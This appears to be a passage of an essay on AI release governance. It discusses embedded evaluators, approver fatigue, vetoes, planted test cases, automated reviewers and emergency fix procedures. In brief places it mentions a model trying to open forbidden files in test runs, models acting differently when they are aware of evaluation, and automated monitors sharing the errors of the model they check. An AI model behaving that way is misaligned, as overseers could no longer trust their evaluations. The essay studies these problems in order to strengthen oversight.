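The evaluators now working inside AI companies are the closest existing example, although the companies brought them in for other reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it has given a team from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic did have a veto over METR's earlier review of part of its August Risk Report but made no redactions,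 according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 16, names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay.

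Outside testers used to receive a model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests this late could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. Giving testers earlier access also spreads the review over months, so less depends on how reviewers feel just before release.

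But these evaluators only assess and report, and the companies' own leaders still decide whether to release. The evaluators would protect that decision from the leaders' shared condition only if the leaders had to wait for their conclusions or the evaluators had a vote.

Their access and independence are also in dispute. METR says in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. METR's staff could see this evidence, but the redactions limit what the public can check. At OpenAI, the limits affect the evaluators themselves. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo says that OpenAI narrowed its pilot, which could prevent a firm conclusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in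 *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Social ties also affect evaluators' condition. Evaluators who spend months in a company's offices may start to keep its hours and share its excitement about a breakthrough. Shorter stays reduce this risk but leave less time to learn how the company's systems work.

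### A veto for each approver

With the invented miss rates used earlier, a panel of three would let 7.6% of dangers through by majority vote, compared with 1.3% if each member had a veto. A veto lowers the amount of evidence the panel needs to refuse a release, but it doesn't make any member better at spotting danger.

People also have to dare to use a veto. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, participants often gave an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line after everyone else in the room had given it. They did so only about a quarter as often when one other person gave the right answer. Approvers could write down their votes before any discussion, so that an objector doesn't have to hear everyone else agree first. This would take almost no extra effort. The veto itself has greater drawbacks, because one mistaken or stubborn person can hold up a good release, and an executive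 who wants the launch knows whom to pressure.

### Shorter hours during a review

Rest is the most direct remedy for lost sensitivity, and a company could limit working hours just for the weeks of a review. The limit would have to cover the people who prepare the evidence as well as those who vote. Hospital trials give some support for banning very long shifts, but not if the ban leaves each person on shift with more work.

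Five reviewers who each work 80 hours a week do 400 hours of work. If the company limited them to 50 hours each, it would need eight reviewers or 60% more time for the same work. If it provides neither, reviewers will probably rush or work unrecorded hours at home.

### Planted test cases

Airport security software sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag. If the screener misses it, the software shows her an alert. This measures her performance and also addresses a problem with searching for rare things.

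In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. The group later found that people who rarely saw a target missed more of them mainly because they needed more evidence before reporting one. Short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback reduced the misses.

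Supervisors of AI agents have the same difficulty, because most requests are harmless. Suppose a supervisor handles 200 requests a day, of which 2 are unsafe. If the company plants 8 more unsafe requests, about 5% of her requests are unsafe instead of 1%, for only 4% more work. The planted requests must do no harm if she approves them. They must also look real, or she may learn to spot them and relax about everything else.

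Twice a year, a company could test its approvers by giving them the complete file for a fictional model, with a serious flaw in an appendix, and seeing whether anyone finds it. This would take days of senior people's time and wouldn't show how reliable any one of them is, but it could show that nobody on the panel reads the appendices.

Fewer requests might help supervisors too. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had better experiences when they focused on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. However, the researchers recorded how participants felt, not how many errors they caught. A supervisor who checks only where she expects mistakes will also miss any that occur elsewhere.

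### Automated reviewers

An automated reviewer doesn't get tired or hurry to leave. It can read every log, including those from the 3 bad runs in 200, and apply the same instructions at midnight as at noon. It should help most with lapses of attention and the optional work that tired people avoid.

An AI reviewer may miss the same things as the system it reviews, especially if both come from the same company and learned from similar data. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that when two models both got a question wrong on one set of test questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The models in that study are now old, but the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, so better models may not solve the problem.

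Suppose an approver misses 12% of dangers and an automated reviewer misses 10%. If their misses are unrelated, they both miss the same 1.2% of dangers. If the reviewer misses half of the dangers that the approver misses, that overlap rises to 6%. The approver may also read less carefully because she trusts the automated review, which would raise her miss rate.

A company can test an automated reviewer on thousands of planted cases, which no person would tolerate, but the results may not carry over to real cases. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behaviour. Automated review works better alongside the outside approver than as a replacement, because the approver can question whether the tests measured the right thing.

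### If the deadline is the real cause

A sceptic can argue that these measures don't address the underlying cause. Companies compete for customers and investors, so they set tight launch dates, which keep people up late and also make it harder to refuse a release. Tired approvers would then approve dangerous models more often than rested ones even if tiredness had no effect on their judgment, and letting them sleep would not reduce those approvals.

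This view has a lot of support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes AI companies as racing for market share and investors' money, and questions whether they should regulate themselves. Amodei also says that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Anthropic waits 14 days, much less than the 60 to 90 he recommends, and The Straits Times attributes the gap to the pressure on AI companies to satisfy investors and keep up with rivals. Häggström criticises Amodei for being unwilling to adopt the longer wait unless competitors do too. The OpenAI executives who rejected their employees' warnings cited the schedule, and Vaughan's account of Challenger doesn't depend on anyone's lack of sleep. There is also a risk that a company will advertise its well-rested approvers while keeping the deadline that pushes them to approve.

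But the two diagnoses predict different results if approvers vote again after a week of good sleep, with the same evidence and launch date. If their condition matters, they will withdraw more of the approvals they gave when tired than of those they gave when rested. If only incentives matter, they should withdraw both at the same rate. If the company instead postpones the launch, and approvers become stricter without sleeping more, the deadline was affecting them directly. Real releases are too rare for these comparisons. Exercises with invented models would provide more cases, but they would test the effect of condition better than that of incentives, because no money depends on them.

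The diagnoses also call for different remedies. Limits on hours help only if the approver's condition matters, and separating pay from launch dates helps only if incentives matter. Legal liability is another way to change incentives, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers it vital but insufficient. Criteria written in advance, a movable launch date and an outside approver with a veto should help under either diagnosis, so a company that doesn't know which is right should start with those.

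Incentives probably explain more of the known cases than fatigue does. But rest could still prevent some mistakes, because deadlines may cause some of them by making people lose sleep. A rule about rest can also change the incentives if it binds everyone. Passenger airlines, for example, don't lose customers to each other by obeying duty limits that apply to all of them.

Without such a rule, good practices might spread through recruitment. Amodei says he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. Reasonable hours during reviews could spread the same way. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's strategy of leading by example also encourages others to race towards more powerful AI, which would bring back the pressure that keeps approvers up late.

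### The launch night with three changes

The head of safety's company could have adopted three changes: criteria written in advance, a second vote after a wait, and a veto for an approver outside the sprint. With those in place, the 3 bad runs would have triggered the criterion about forbidden files, and she would have had nothing to approve on Thursday night.

On Friday, engineers correct the suspected fault in the test and begin 400 new runs. If the fault explains everything, all of them should be clean. If the model really tries to open forbidden files in 1.5% of runs, the chance that all 400 are clean is very small:

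0.985⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.002

Even 400 clean runs would not rule out a rarer tendency. If the model does this in only 0.3% of runs, there is still a 30% chance that all 400 are clean. So someone also has to find the cause in the logs, as the criterion requires.

The outside approver reads the logs separately. On Monday, she and the head of safety each write down a vote, and a single no stops the release. If both say yes, they vote again on Thursday, by which time the head of safety has had a week to catch up on sleep. The outside approver's bad nights should also be unrelated to the head of safety's. In the earlier example, this independence more than halved the chance that both miss a danger.

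The launch is at least a week late, and a rival may launch first. The procedure also doesn't protect against dangers that the tests and criteria don't cover.

### When waiting does harm

The same procedure would be a bad way to handle an urgent security fix. Suppose attackers have found a flaw in a model that is already in use, and are breaking into 50 customers' accounts an hour. The engineers have a fix ready at half past eleven at night. Waiting is worthwhile only if:

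(p₁ − p₂) × H > h × t

Here p₁ is the chance that a tired team installs a faulty fix, p₂ is the chance that a rested team does, and H is the harm a faulty fix would cause. Each hour of waiting does harm h, and the wait lasts t hours.

Suppose p₁ is 5%, p₂ is 1%, and a faulty fix does as much harm as 500 stolen accounts before someone reverses it. Waiting until nine in the morning would prevent expected harm equal to 20 stolen accounts (0.04 × 500) but allow 475 accounts to be stolen (50 × 9.5), so the company should install the fix at once. For the new model, H could be enormous and partly irreversible, while a week's delay mostly costs money, so the same calculation would usually favour waiting.

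A company therefore needs a separate route for emergencies. A rested engineer in another time zone could approve the fix, and the permission could expire after three days unless the usual panel confirms it. Routine repairs need a quick route as well, since no panel could vote twice on 18,000 security issues.

People under pressure to launch will be tempted to call ordinary changes emergencies, so the quick route should accept only changes that close the flaw or switch off the affected feature. If a manager adds a new capability to the same update, the whole update should wait for the ordinary vote.
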